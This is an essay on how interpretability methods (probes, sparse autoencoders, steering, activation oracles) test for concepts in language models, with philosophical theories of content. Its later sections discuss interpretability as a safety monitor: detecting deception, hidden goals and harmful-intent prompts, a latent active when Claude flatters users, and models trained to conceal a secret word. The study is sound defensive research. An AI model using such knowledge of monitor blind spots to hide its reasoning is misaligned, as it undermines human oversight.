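There is always a third direction between any two, so if every direction were a feature, there would be infinitely many features, and Grindrod finds it hard to see how they could form a network of separate nodes. He replies that most directions don't mean anything. One latent in Gemma-2-2B responds to salt and another to air conditioning, but nobody would expect a meaningful feature halfway between them. Nor would anyone expect one halfway between Claude's features for Helen Keller and Jane Goodall, although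 these lie close together. He concludes that features can still form a network as long as they are countable, but concedes that some meanings look continuous, such as the height at which a person counts as tall.

The weekdays support Grindrod's reply if Gupta and colleagues are right that nothing lies between Monday and Tuesday, but colours and temperatures don't support it. Between any two temperatures, for example, there is another that is just as meaningful.

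The differential view needs features to be separate from one another, with gaps between them. Grindrod states the view as a comparison of lists of nearest neighbours, and a continuous feature has no nearest neighbour with which to begin such a list. Countability isn't quite the right condition, because it doesn't guarantee gaps. The temperatures that can be written as fractions are countable, but there is always another one between any two of them, so none has a nearest neighbour.

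One solution is to choose a finite sample, as Stine and Deitrick do when they define meaning for a chosen set of symbols. Researchers could compare how two models arrange the same thirty shades of colour, but a shade's neighbours would then depend on which shades were chosen. Similarly, an autoencoder covers a curve with a finite set of latents. In a small dictionary, the nearest neighbours of a latent for mild weather might be latents for cold and hot weather. In a larger dictionary for the same model, they might all be latents for slightly different mild temperatures.

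Another solution is to compare distances instead of neighbour lists for continuous features, since distances are defined between any two points. But distances are the least consistent measure across models. The differential view therefore works best for concepts with clear gaps between them, such as the days of the week or individual people.

### Same structure, different subject

Two systems with exactly the same structure might still be about different things. Suppose a model placed the seven days of the week evenly around a circle. Every day would then have the same pattern of distances to the others, and there would be 14 ways to match the circle to the real week, since any of the seven points could be Monday and the days could run in either direction. Relations to other concepts would help tell the days apart, because Sunday is closer to church and Monday to work, but we would then have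 to explain what fixes the concepts of church and work.

Adding more relations may never be enough to fix a concept. In Putnam's example of a second Earth, "water" has the same relations to other words on both planets, but it refers to H₂O on one and to a different substance, XYZ, on the other. The example depends on the intuition that reference is part of meaning. Someone who thinks that meaning depends only on relations between words could reply that "water" means the same on both planets.

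The philosopher Paul Churchland hoped to answer Fodor and Lepore with a method that measures whether networks with different numbers of units arrange their internal states in similar ways. Fodor and Lepore replied that this compares the states themselves, not what they are about. A match between two states shows that they have the same content only if similar arrangements always go with similar contents, and Fodor and Lepore saw no argument for that.

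The methods for comparing models avoid this problem only by using information from outside the structure. Researchers know that two internal states correspond because the same picture caused both, or because a translator paired two sentences. An atomist will point out that the picture's role is causal. Churchland had also allowed that causal relations to the world might fix what the dimensions of a space stand for. Fodor and Lepore asked why, in that case, causal relations shouldn't also fix the content of every other concept, such as the concept of a dog.

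A defender of the differential view can answer that causes need to fix only some concepts. Nobody has met a unicorn, but people know that unicorns are like horses and that their horns are a little like a narwhal's. These relations to familiar concepts could give the concept of a unicorn its content. Many of the concepts that a language model learns only from text might get their content in the same way, provided that something else connects enough of its other concepts to the world.

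## Can a concept be present by one test and absent by another?

Researchers can test whether a model has a concept by probing, dictionary learning, circuit analysis or similarity comparison. These tests can give conflicting results for the same concept in the same model, even a tiny one.

### Four tests on one small model

Suppose a model's activation vectors contain three numbers. Two inputs with the concept C have the vectors (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1), and two inputs without it have the vectors (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The model's output is the second number minus the third.

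A probe finds C. The average vector is (2, 0.5, 0.5) with C and (0, 0.5, 0.5) without it, so the difference of means is (2, 0, 0). Both inputs with C score 4 and both inputs without it score 0, so a cut-off of 2 classifies all four correctly.

Dictionary learning may miss C. The obvious dictionary has one latent for each axis, with the first representing C. It uses two latents for each input with C and one for each of the others, an average of 1.5. A dictionary with four latents, one for each input, uses only one at a time. Its sparsity penalty is also lower. It represents (2, 1, 0) with one latent at a strength of about 2.24, the vector's length, while the separate axes need strengths of 2 and 1, which add up to 3. An ordinary encoder can produce such latents. For example, the weights (1, 1, −1) with an offset of −1 give a positive sum only for (2, 1, 0). Both dictionaries rebuild every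 vector exactly, so if there is room for a fourth latent, sparsity favours the dictionary with no latent for C alone.

This happens partly because C occurs in so few combinations. If C occurred with many other features, a dictionary of limited size could not hold all the compounds and would be more likely to include C.

The causal test shows that the model never uses C. Setting the first number to zero changes (2, 1, 0) to (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 1), but the outputs stay at 1 and −1. An inferential-role theorist would therefore deny that the model has the concept. However, removing the compound latent for (2, 1, 0) changes the output from 1 to 0. A researcher who had labelled that latent "C" might conclude that the model uses C, although the change comes entirely from the second number.

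Finally, the two inputs with C are about 1.41 apart, and each is at least 2 away from both inputs without it. They are each other's nearest neighbours, so C is visible in the pattern of distances. If a second model stores the same numbers in a different order, (y, z, x) instead of (x, y, z), and calculates the same output from them, every distance stays the same, but the first model's probe uses the wrong number. Its scores are 2 and 0 for the two inputs with C and also for the two without it, so no cut-off does better than chance. A new probe fitted to the second model, (0, 0, 2), works perfectly.

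| Test | Result | Is C present? |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-of-means probe | Classifies all four inputs correctly | Yes, but the same direction fails in the second model |
| Sparsest dictionary | Has one latent for each input | No, not as a separate entry |
| Deleting the first number | Never changes the output | No, it has no causal role |
| Distances between inputs | Inputs with C are each other's nearest neighbours | Yes, in both models |

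Real models also store similar information in different coordinates. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, transferred probes for truthfulness and sentiment between three language models from different families. They first used neutral text to fit a linear map from one model's activation space to the other's. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91% of the target model's above-chance probing performance. For example, if a probe fitted to the target model were 90% accurate on a yes-or-no question, a transferred one would be about 82 to 86% accurate. In 11 of 12 pairs of models, steering with the difference of means kept a smaller share of its effect than the probe did.

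### Turning Fodor's conditions into tests

Even tests based on a single theory can disagree. Lovering and Pavlick's *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (2022) turns several of Fodor's conditions for concepts into four tests. Fodor held that concepts apply to things in the world, are parts of more complex thoughts, and act as causes in the mind, although their effects do not determine their content.

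Lovering and Pavlick made simple pictures in 18 classes, each with its own combination of layout, shape and outline. A "dax", for example, was a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. They ran the pictures through five image models and trained linear classifiers on the resulting activations, some to predict the class and others to predict the individual properties.

The first test was whether changing one property of a picture, such as replacing ovals with rectangles, changed the predicted class as it should. The predictions were about 98% accurate. In a harder version, 99% of the training pictures in each class had the same colour, so a model could learn the colour instead of the shape. Models pretrained on other pictures still scored 75% on new pictures that broke this pattern, compared with 5.6% for guessing.

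The second test was whether a classifier trained to detect a property such as "vertical" in only one class could also detect it in other classes. These classifiers were about 75% accurate on classes they had not been trained on. The models largely passed the third test, in which Lovering and Pavlick erased one property from the activations and checked whether the others remained.

All five models failed the last test. Erasing the layout should have made classes that differed only in layout indistinguishable, but the class predictions still distinguished them far better than chance. So the layout was present in the sense that a classifier could find it and researchers could remove it, but removing it did not have the expected effect.

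One explanation is that the models represented compounds such as "horizontal oval" as well as the separate properties, and used the compounds to predict the class. This resembles the small model's dictionary, in which C appears only combined with something else. Another explanation is that the erasing method was too weak. Lovering and Pavlick reported results from removing only the most prominent direction for each property, and removing more directions damaged all the properties. The failure is therefore only weak evidence that the models did not use the separate properties.

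### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared detection and steering on a much larger scale. They took 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B, from the published labels of sparse autoencoder latents. A language model wrote texts that expressed each concept, as well as difficult counterexamples that used a related word in another sense.

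Their detection score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. To test steering, they changed the model's activations as it answered ordinary instructions. Another model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and being fluent (f). The overall score is

score = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

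or zero if any of the three is zero. An answer that gets 2, 2 and 1 therefore scores 1.5. These are the averages over the four layers:

| Method | Detection (0.5 = guessing) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic regression probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Latent with the concept as its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Latent that best detects the concept in labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
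| Asking the model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The two kinds of probe detected concepts equally well, but the difference of means steered more than twice as well. Choosing the latent that best detected a concept greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. Wu and colleagues conclude that "better classification does not directly lead to better steering". Sadeghi and Becker later tested a range of directions between the difference of means and one adjusted for how the activations vary together. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for probing was not the best for steering.

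Neither column settles whether a model has a concept. A classifier that used only each text's word counts, not the model's activations, scored 0.914 for detection, so high detection scores are weak evidence about what the model represents. Low steering scores don't show that a concept is missing, because the same models could write about most of the concepts when prompted. They show only that adding these directions was a poor way to make the models write about those concepts.

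The latents may also have had poor labels. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic labelling tends to describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, found that latents that are good at detection tend not to be good at steering, which is another reason for the gap. For each latent they sampled from the two Gemma models, they listed the 20 tokens that its direction most directly promotes. A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. Its output score measures how much amplifying the latent raises the probability of a listed token after the neutral opening "In my experience,".

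One latent for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Strongly amplifying it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair. Latents with high input scores were mostly in early layers, those with high output scores were mostly in late layers, and few scored high on both. An atomist, who looks at what causes a representation, would have more reason to treat the "primary" latent as a concept, while someone who thinks use fixes a concept would find the "hair" latent more promising.

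When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, the average steering score on the AxBench concepts rose from 0.293 to 0.546 in one layer of the larger model and from 0.387 to 0.470 in another. However, these averages cover only the latents that passed the filter, which identifies latents that can steer a model but does not improve steering for concepts whose latents cannot.

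### A reply with better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) describe *Steering LLMs?* as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They replaced the automatic labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag posts with topics such as "baseball". They matched a latent to a tag if the latent was active more often in posts with that tag than in others. In one example, they asked Gemma-2-9B how to say "good evening" in French while amplifying a latent tagged "alcohol". The model answered "Bonsoir" and added a warning about excessive drinking. This response scored 1.5.

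For several forums, the average steering score was about the same as that of LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that had scored about 0.6 on the same model in AxBench. Prompting still worked better. Jørgensen and Hansen also filtered latents by output score, but leaving out this filter made little difference, so latents chosen only because they detected a topic often steered the model towards it too.

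This may conflict with Arad and colleagues' findings less than it seems. A tag describes the topic of a whole post, while the input score concerns single tokens, and a latent that tracks the topic may have more influence on what the model writes next. But Jørgensen and Hansen don't show that well-labelled latents always steer a model well. They used only the 50 best matches between latents and common tags, and could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well with the same method.

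Steering scores also depend on how broadly the judging model applies a concept. Amplifying a latent tagged "spain" led Gemma to write a code comment in Spanish, and the judge gave the output a zero on whether it included the concept. A person might well count the Spanish as a sign of the latent's effect.

### When the label is wrong

A latent can pass both kinds of test and still represent something other than its label. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined published autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 latents for each of its 32 layers. They adopted Freiesleben's condition about effects on the output and also required the relevant part of the model to be active when the concept is present.

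One latent in layer 18, labelled as mentions of coffee, did well on both tests. It responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese. Amplifying it changed the model's completion of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee.

Another latent, in layer 29, was labelled "references to coffee" but also responded to "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it while the model completed a sentence about people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin". The latent meets both conditions for the letters "coff" rather than for coffee. A latent labelled "Morocco" also responded to "morsel" and "morals", and steering with it affected other words containing "mor". Detection and steering agree in both cases, but the labels are wrong.

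In other cases the tests gave different results. A latent whose label mentioned pigeons responded to "Racing Pigeon", but when Ronge and colleagues amplified it at three different strengths and asked for an example of a bird, the model named the American robin each time. When they amplified a tennis latent and asked for the model's favourite sport, the answer changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at twice that strength. The soccer answer could be chance, because the model picks words partly at random and Ronge and colleagues show only one continuation for each strength.

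They also found five latents with coffee in their labels in layer 18 and wrote ten phrases to fit each label, such as "WiFi" for the one about café culture. The latent with the matching label responded most strongly on only two of the five lists. The latent for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" didn't respond to the word "coffee" alone but did respond to "cup of poison". In another layer, a latent labelled as discussions of climate change was active on 96.67% of all tokens.

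Ronge and colleagues say these are examples, not a representative sample, so the examples can't show how often labels fail. They also don't show that the model lacks the concepts in the labels. The latent in layer 18 is good evidence that the model represents coffee, whatever the latent in layer 29 represents.

They recommend that safety researchers focus less on what features represent and more on predicting the effects of changing them. This gives priority to the causal test. In the small model, it would mean ignoring C, because removing C has no effect.

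### Three grades of success

Some of the disagreement arises because tests demand different amounts. Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat a concept as a set of activation vectors, C, and compare it with the region θ where one or more chosen latents are all active. The mismatch has two parts:

error = (size of the part of C outside θ) + (size of the part of θ outside C)

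They distinguish three grades of success:

- **Detection** requires only the first part to be zero, so the latents cover every case of the concept but may cover much else.
- **Separation** requires both parts to be zero on the observed data, so the latents also exclude every observed case that lacks the concept.
- **Approximation** requires both parts to be zero everywhere, including in empty space where new cases might appear.

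The latent in layer 29 detects the word "coffee" but doesn't separate it from "coffin". AxBench's "detection" test is closer to a test of separation, because false positives lower the score.

Because each latent in a standard autoencoder has a flat boundary, the region where several are active together is convex. Zhang and colleagues prove that a group of latents can separate a concept only if no observed case outside the concept lies within the smallest convex region that contains it. A group can approximate a concept arbitrarily closely only if the concept is convex, apart from negligible exceptions. Gärdenfors also requires natural concepts to be convex.

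They also trained small autoencoders on artificial clusters of points in a plane. For one concept, one latent achieved perfect separation (an F1 score of 1), but the best group of latents they found for approximation scored 0.93. A perfect result on a test set may therefore not extend to unfamiliar cases.

The grade can also depend on the dictionary. In the small model, a latent that switches on when the first number is above 1 separates C perfectly, even though the model never uses C. The latent doesn't approximate C, because it would also switch on for (50, 0, 0), which is far from every example. With the sparsest dictionary, C fails even detection, because no latent is active on both inputs that have C.

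Finally, the result can depend on whether researchers start with the concept or with the latents. Zhang and colleagues took each concept in their artificial data, found the group of latents that matched it best, and then looked for the concept that best matched that group. With only 4 latents in the dictionary, they ended up with a different concept in 69% of cases. With 128 latents, this fell to 10%, but mismatches were still more common for concepts that overlapped. The data had only two dimensions and at most 12 concepts, so the rates in language models could be very different. But the same mismatch could occur there if, for example, the latent that best matches "coffee" in some layer is best described as a detector of the letters "coff".

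## Do the methods really commit anyone to these theories?

A researcher can train a sparse autoencoder and still reject atomism. Theories of concepts are mostly attempts to explain what gives a representation its content, whereas researchers mostly use the methods to find vehicles, the internal states that have the content. If explaining content and finding vehicles are separate tasks, using a method doesn't commit anyone to the theory it resembles.

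Williams and colleagues treat questions about vehicles and questions about content as different lines of research. One question about vehicles is whether a model stores a feature in a single neuron or along a direction that runs across many, while one about content is whether a language model represents causes and effects in the world or only patterns among words. Even a complete map of a model's neurons and directions would leave open whether any of them represent the world.

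Grindrod, for example, thinks the flat dictionary suggests atomism but defends holism about the same latents. He also describes the picture of meaning that language models seem to embody, without claiming that it is correct.

The objection has less force against prototype theory. Machery, in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, argues that philosophers' and psychologists' theories of concepts are about different things. Psychologists mostly describe the information that people keep in memory and use in thinking. A prototype is a way of organising that information, so prototype theory makes a claim about vehicles as well. Finding that a model stores an average for each category would support the theory, whatever gives the averages their content.

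### Labels need a criterion

Researchers can train an autoencoder without making any claim about content, but they make one when they label a latent. The label "references to coffee" was wrong for the latent that also responded to "coffin", and judging it wrong requires some idea of what makes a label right. Similarly, a probe's direction is a list of numbers, and calling it the truth direction is a claim about its content.

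In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers identifies two principles behind most theories of content. The information principle is that a state represents what it correlates with under the relevant conditions. The use principle is that a state represents X if it drives processing and behaviour directed at X. Someone who labels a latent by reading the texts that activate it relies on the information principle, and someone who labels it by steering the model with it relies on the use principle. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. The use principle works better for those but often leaves several interpretations open, so theorists increasingly combine the two.

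Relying on information doesn't make anyone an atomist, because atomists also claim that a concept's relations to other concepts contribute nothing to its content. A doctor can diagnose measles from a rash without thinking that the rash is the disease. In the same way, an inferential-role theorist can treat the texts that activate a latent as evidence of what it represents, while holding that it represents this because of its role in inference.

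Even theorists who agree that correlation determines what a state represents disagree about which correlation matters. Suppose a state in an image model activated only for dogs during training, but now also activates for robot dogs, which didn't exist then. If the training environment determines what the state represents, it represents dogs, and activating for a robot dog is a mistake. If the present environment does, the state may represent dog-like things, and the same activation is not a mistake.

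Researchers therefore need a criterion of content to label a latent, but not a whole theory of concepts. They can postpone choosing a criterion until the evidence conflicts, as it did for the many latents in Gemma that responded to one thing and promoted another.

### One method can serve several theories

Suppose two people use the same autoencoder, whose dictionary has latents for coffee, tea and coffins with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). One reads the labels one at a time and finds three unrelated entries. The other calculates cosine similarities and gets 0.8 for coffee and tea and 0 for the other two pairs, the kind of pattern that fixes meaning on the differential view.

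Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, argues that language models represent things both by directions and by distances between activations, but that distances represent something only if the model computes with them. Attention heads do this. A head compares the vectors *x* and *y* of two tokens by calculating

(*W*₁*x*) · (*W*₂*y*)

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are matrices that the model has learned. Older recurrent networks compress a text into a single hidden state and have no operation that compares the vectors, so Mallory doesn't count the distances in them as representing anything.

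The formula also shows how a table of cosine similarities could mislead. The matrices can stretch some directions and erase others, so a head may respond to a different similarity from the one the researcher measured. If both matrices kept only the second number in each vector, the head would treat coffee and coffins as the same and tea as different.

Probes are just as flexible. Chalmers describes work by Kenneth Li and colleagues, who trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read the position of the pieces from its activations. They then changed the activity for one square from that of a black piece to that of a white piece, and the network made moves that suited a white piece. The probe gave evidence that the activations contained information about the board, and the intervention gave evidence that the network used it.

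Philosophers have encouraged researchers to combine the two. Williams and colleagues recount how Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann criticised early probes for models' beliefs, arguing that the probes generalised poorly and that a state that carries information isn't a belief unless the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark designed their datasets and interventions partly in response.

Williams and colleagues offer such cases as evidence that interpretability needs philosophy. Another of their cases is research on introspection. Early studies measured only whether models' reports about themselves were accurate, but philosophers pointed out that a model could infer an accurate report without direct access to its internal states. Later studies therefore tested whether a model predicts its own behaviour better than a second model trained on the first model's outputs. Williams and colleagues accept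 that interpretability researchers can do some of this philosophy themselves, but warn that these researchers may reinvent existing work. The cases show that philosophers have improved experiments, but not that the field would have stalled without philosophers.

### Is there one right way to divide up a model?

Researchers often treat feature splitting as a problem because they assume that a model has one true set of features. Williams and colleagues question this assumption. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells, and none of these is the only correct level. Someone who wants to control a model's output may likewise need a different set of features from someone who wants to know how the model generalises. This position is called explanatory pluralism.

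Pluralism makes some disagreements between dictionaries less worrying. If one dictionary has a single latent for mathematics and another has separate latents for algebra and geometry, both could be right. But a latent for words beginning with "s" that stays off for "short" works poorly for almost any purpose, and researchers can show this by testing it. Once they have chosen a purpose, some divisions serve it better than others.

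### Should researchers stop talking about concepts?

Machery goes further than pluralism. He defines a concept of *x* as a body of information about *x* that people keep in long-term memory and use by default in most kinds of higher thinking. For example, people agree that a cheetah can outrun a man because they don't think of a newborn cheetah or one with arthritis. Information about such cheetahs is background knowledge, which people retrieve only when they need it.

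On this definition, one person can have several concepts of the same thing. Machery gives two signs that two pieces of information, such as that water is transparent and that it consists of H₂O, belong to different concepts. The first is that retrieving one doesn't make the other easier to retrieve. The second is that they lead to conflicting judgments and the person doesn't let either overrule the other. But someone who expects grandmothers to have grey hair may still accept that a young-looking woman is a grandmother because her child has a child. This person lets the belief about descent overrule the one about hair, so both can belong to one concept.

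Machery thinks that people typically have a prototype, a set of remembered examples and a causal theory for the same category, so he would drop the single notion of a concept. A review, *Doing without concepts by Edouard Machery* (2010), objects that he multiplies concepts instead of eliminating them, since prototypes, examples and theories all meet his definition of a concept. *Unity amidst heterogeneity in theories of concepts* (2010) suggests that a unified theory could survive if it separated what makes something a particular concept from the mental structures involved. This is close to the distinction between content and vehicle. *theoretical indispensability of concepts* (2020) defends the traditional view that concepts are the constituents of thoughts, and argues that Machery's own account of how people process concepts is hard to understand without it.

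Machery's argument doesn't automatically apply to language models, because it rests on evidence that people store several kinds of information about a category. Comparing a model's vectors with either category averages or individual examples sorts items well, but this doesn't show that the model stores both. Researchers could look for Machery's signs directly, for example by activating a model's features for the appearance of water and checking whether its features for the chemistry of water then become easier to activate.

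His definition also suggests a way to decide which inferences belong to a concept. In an experiment by Lawrence Barsalou, people were equally quick to confirm that skunks smell whether or not the sentence they had just read was about the smell. They were quicker to confirm that a roof can be walked on after reading about a roof creaking under a repairman. If a model's feature for smell was active whenever "skunk" appeared in the text, but its feature for being walked on was active for only some sentences about roofs, only the smell would be part of the default information. But this would show what the model retrieves by default, which may differ from what the word means.

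Interpretability researchers could partly follow Machery by replacing "the model has the concept of deception" with "a linear probe detects deceptive statements", which is more precise and loses little. But they would still need a reason to think that a probe, a latent and a circuit are all about deception, so the question of content would remain. That makes pluralism about concepts more attractive than elimination. Researchers could use one notion of concept for detection and another for reasoning, if they say which they mean.

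### Do networks learn human concepts?

Freiesleben avoids the dispute over what concepts are by considering only what they do. Someone with a concept can recognise what it applies to and perform tasks that depend on it. He calls a concept human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it.

By this standard, Freiesleben finds mixed evidence that networks learn human concepts. People can adapt a trained image network to a new task with little extra data, so the network must have learned something more general than the quirks of its first dataset. Tests with concept activation vectors also suggest that networks use colours to recognise fire engines. But noise that people can't see can make a classifier mistake a panda for a gibbon. He concludes that networks probably learn both human concepts and non-human ones, such as the typical texture of a sweater, which is a reliable clue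 that people don't use.

He is more sceptical that single units represent human concepts. One well-known method, network dissection, compares the parts of an image where a unit is most active with the parts that people have marked as showing a concept:

overlap = area in both / area in either

The method counted a unit as a detector if the overlap was at least 0.04. Suppose a unit responds to 100 pixels and people have marked 100 pixels as a wheel, but only eight pixels are in both areas. The two areas cover 192 pixels in total, so the overlap is 8/192, or about 0.042. The unit passes even though 92% of its response is outside the wheel. The best examples had an overlap of only about 0.3. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane".

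In a follow-up study, removing units reduced accuracy on the relevant class by about 8% on average, though by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm. That inference is uncertain, because redundant units could matter much more together than separately. His evidence also comes mostly from image classifiers and gives little reason to doubt directions that run across many units. Cammarata's more recent audits give a more favourable picture of single neurons in a language model.

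### Is usefulness enough?

Some researchers would rather ask whether a feature is useful than what it represents. Barez and colleagues list six orientations in the field, including pragmatic interpretability, which judges work by its results on practical test tasks.

Goedecke's *AI interpretability has the same problems as philosophy of mind* applies to AI a range of views that Dennett set out about human beliefs. At one end is the view that each concept corresponds to a definite thing in the network. A more moderate view is that concepts are real because they help to predict what the model does, even if none has its own location. Other views are that only usefulness matters, or that a better science will replace talk of concepts. Goedecke thinks a pattern exists only insofar as it helps with prediction, and would not trust one until someone had strengthened or weakened it and seen the model's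 behaviour change.

Goedecke compares a probe that learns a task by itself to a mind-reader who knows German. The mind-reader could combine Goedecke's brain responses to various groups of letters into a pattern that occurs whenever he sees a German verb. Goedecke can't recognise German verbs, so the knowledge is the mind-reader's.

Pragmatists can do without a theory of what makes a label true, but they still have to choose between labels. "Coffee" and "words containing *coff*" make the same prediction about a sentence that contains "coffee" but different predictions about one that contains "coffin". A label is useful largely because it predicts untested cases, and the label that predicts them best is usually the one that more plausibly describes the content.

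### Looking for beliefs and goals

Chalmers argues that finding concepts is not enough, whichever theory of concepts is right. If a model's concepts of killing and humans are both active, it might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition leaves out the model's attitude to it, such as belief, desire or intention, which philosophers call a propositional attitude. A model that believes a war has started is very different from one that has starting a war as a goal.

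He proposes a system for "thought logging", which would list a model's most important attitudes as they change. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgment with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and then the goal of making that move. He uses a broad notion of attitude to avoid the question of whether AI systems have minds. Under this notion, even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70.

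A log entry would be correct if the model had the recorded attitude to the recorded proposition. Nobody has a complete theory of when a model has such an attitude, so researchers would have to rely on information and use. The usual principle for goals is that a system desires an outcome if it acts in ways that would bring about that outcome if its beliefs were true.

Existing methods cover parts of this. Researchers have edited a language model so that it says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome and advises people who want to see it to fly there. This looks like a change of belief if belief is judged by use, but the edited model doesn't answer "the Eiffel Tower" when asked to complete a sentence about a tower in Rome. Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained probes for names, for countries, and for which name goes with which country. Together, these probes can recover propositions such as "Greg lives in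 Italy." But training a probe for a proposition requires examples in which the researcher knows whether the proposition is true, and nobody has a comparable set of examples with known goals.

Dictionary learning doesn't need such examples, but someone would still have to work out which latents represent goals. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that is active when Claude flatters the user. Chalmers points out that a model could be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy, just as a person could.

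### Descriptions in plain language

Another approach is to train one language model to describe another's activations in ordinary sentences. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained models to answer questions about activations. They put a placeholder in the oracle's prompt for each activation vector *v* and, after an early layer, changed the placeholder's own vector *h* to

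*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

This rescales *v* to the length of *h* before adding it. The training questions covered a model's instructions, whether a text had some property, and which words came before or after the activations.

An oracle's answer counts as correct if it matches one the researchers already know. In one test, they used models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the models' internals. But an oracle might reconstruct the text a model has read and work out the answer itself, like the mind-reader who knows German.

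To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, then gave them prompts containing only a person's name. The oracle had never seen the facts. When asked questions such as what the person's favourite food was, it was right about 14% of the time for three open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. An untrained oracle was right about 5% of the time on the open models. So oracles can read some information that is present only inside a model, but they often miss it.

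A wrong answer from an activation oracle is hard to interpret. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation represents from what the oracle can put into words, and describes oracles with blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it. Oracles also tend to guess when they are unsure. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that oracles' stated confidence may not reflect the signs of uncertainty in their activations.

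Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a different criterion that requires no known answers. One model turns an activation *h* into a written description *z*, and a second model, R, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training minimises

L = average of ‖*h* − R(*z*)‖²

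The finished systems explained 60 to 80% of the variance in the activations. But as with the paper strips, successful reconstruction doesn't show what the descriptions mean. The two models could in principle use a code in which descriptions of dogs stood for activations about baking, and still get a perfect score. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discouraged this by first training both models on ordinary summaries of texts, then penalising the describer for drifting too far from that starting point.

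The descriptions a system starts with seem to matter a great deal. The forum post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* describes systems that began with implausible descriptions. Training raised their plausibility only from 0.08% to 0.7%, while in systems that began with plausible descriptions it fell from 21% to 7.6%. If this also happens in larger models, the readable descriptions come more from the initial summaries than from the reconstruction score. The post does not call the implausible descriptions false, because a model reading a recipe could conceivably be representing dogs.

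Some errors are easier to identify, as when the text is about a dynasty and a description mentions a king who doesn't appear in it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions usually get the general theme right, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs across neighbouring tokens. They also found that descriptions became more informative during training, but according to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the rate of false claims about the text didn't fall. A better reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee more truthful descriptions.

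Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked descriptions in other ways. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", they replaced rabbits with mice in the description, turned both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another case, an early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in the original language.

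## Which safety-relevant concepts does each method show, and which does it miss?

Safety researchers want to know whether a model is deceiving someone, recognises that a user means harm, suspects it is being tested, or is hiding a goal. Many of their methods start by looking for an internal state associated with the relevant concept. Their success has depended on the kind of method and on the examples and training used.

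### Harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared two probes for detecting prompts whose author wants to cause harm. One was an ordinary linear probe, which can use every number in the activation vector. The other could use only a few latents from a sparse autoencoder. They expected the second probe to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier limited to a few important concepts should be less able to rely on accidental differences between the training examples.

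They fitted the probes to 4,046 prompts, using layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, and tested them on 1,014 prompts of the same kind and 3,850 from other collections. Some of the harmful prompts disguised their purpose, and some of the harmless ones looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The prompts from other collections used different disguises. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a harmful prompt gets a higher score than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

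The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. Single latents from the original dictionary did not fit even the training prompts well. A probe with about 20 latents did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

The latents did worse than an ordinary probe partly because of the quality of the autoencoder's dictionary. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions scored only about 0.002 lower on familiar prompts than one trained on the original vectors, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on new prompts. The autoencoder had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly for unfamiliar cases. Training it further on chat conversations closed about half the gap between the latents and the ordinary probe.

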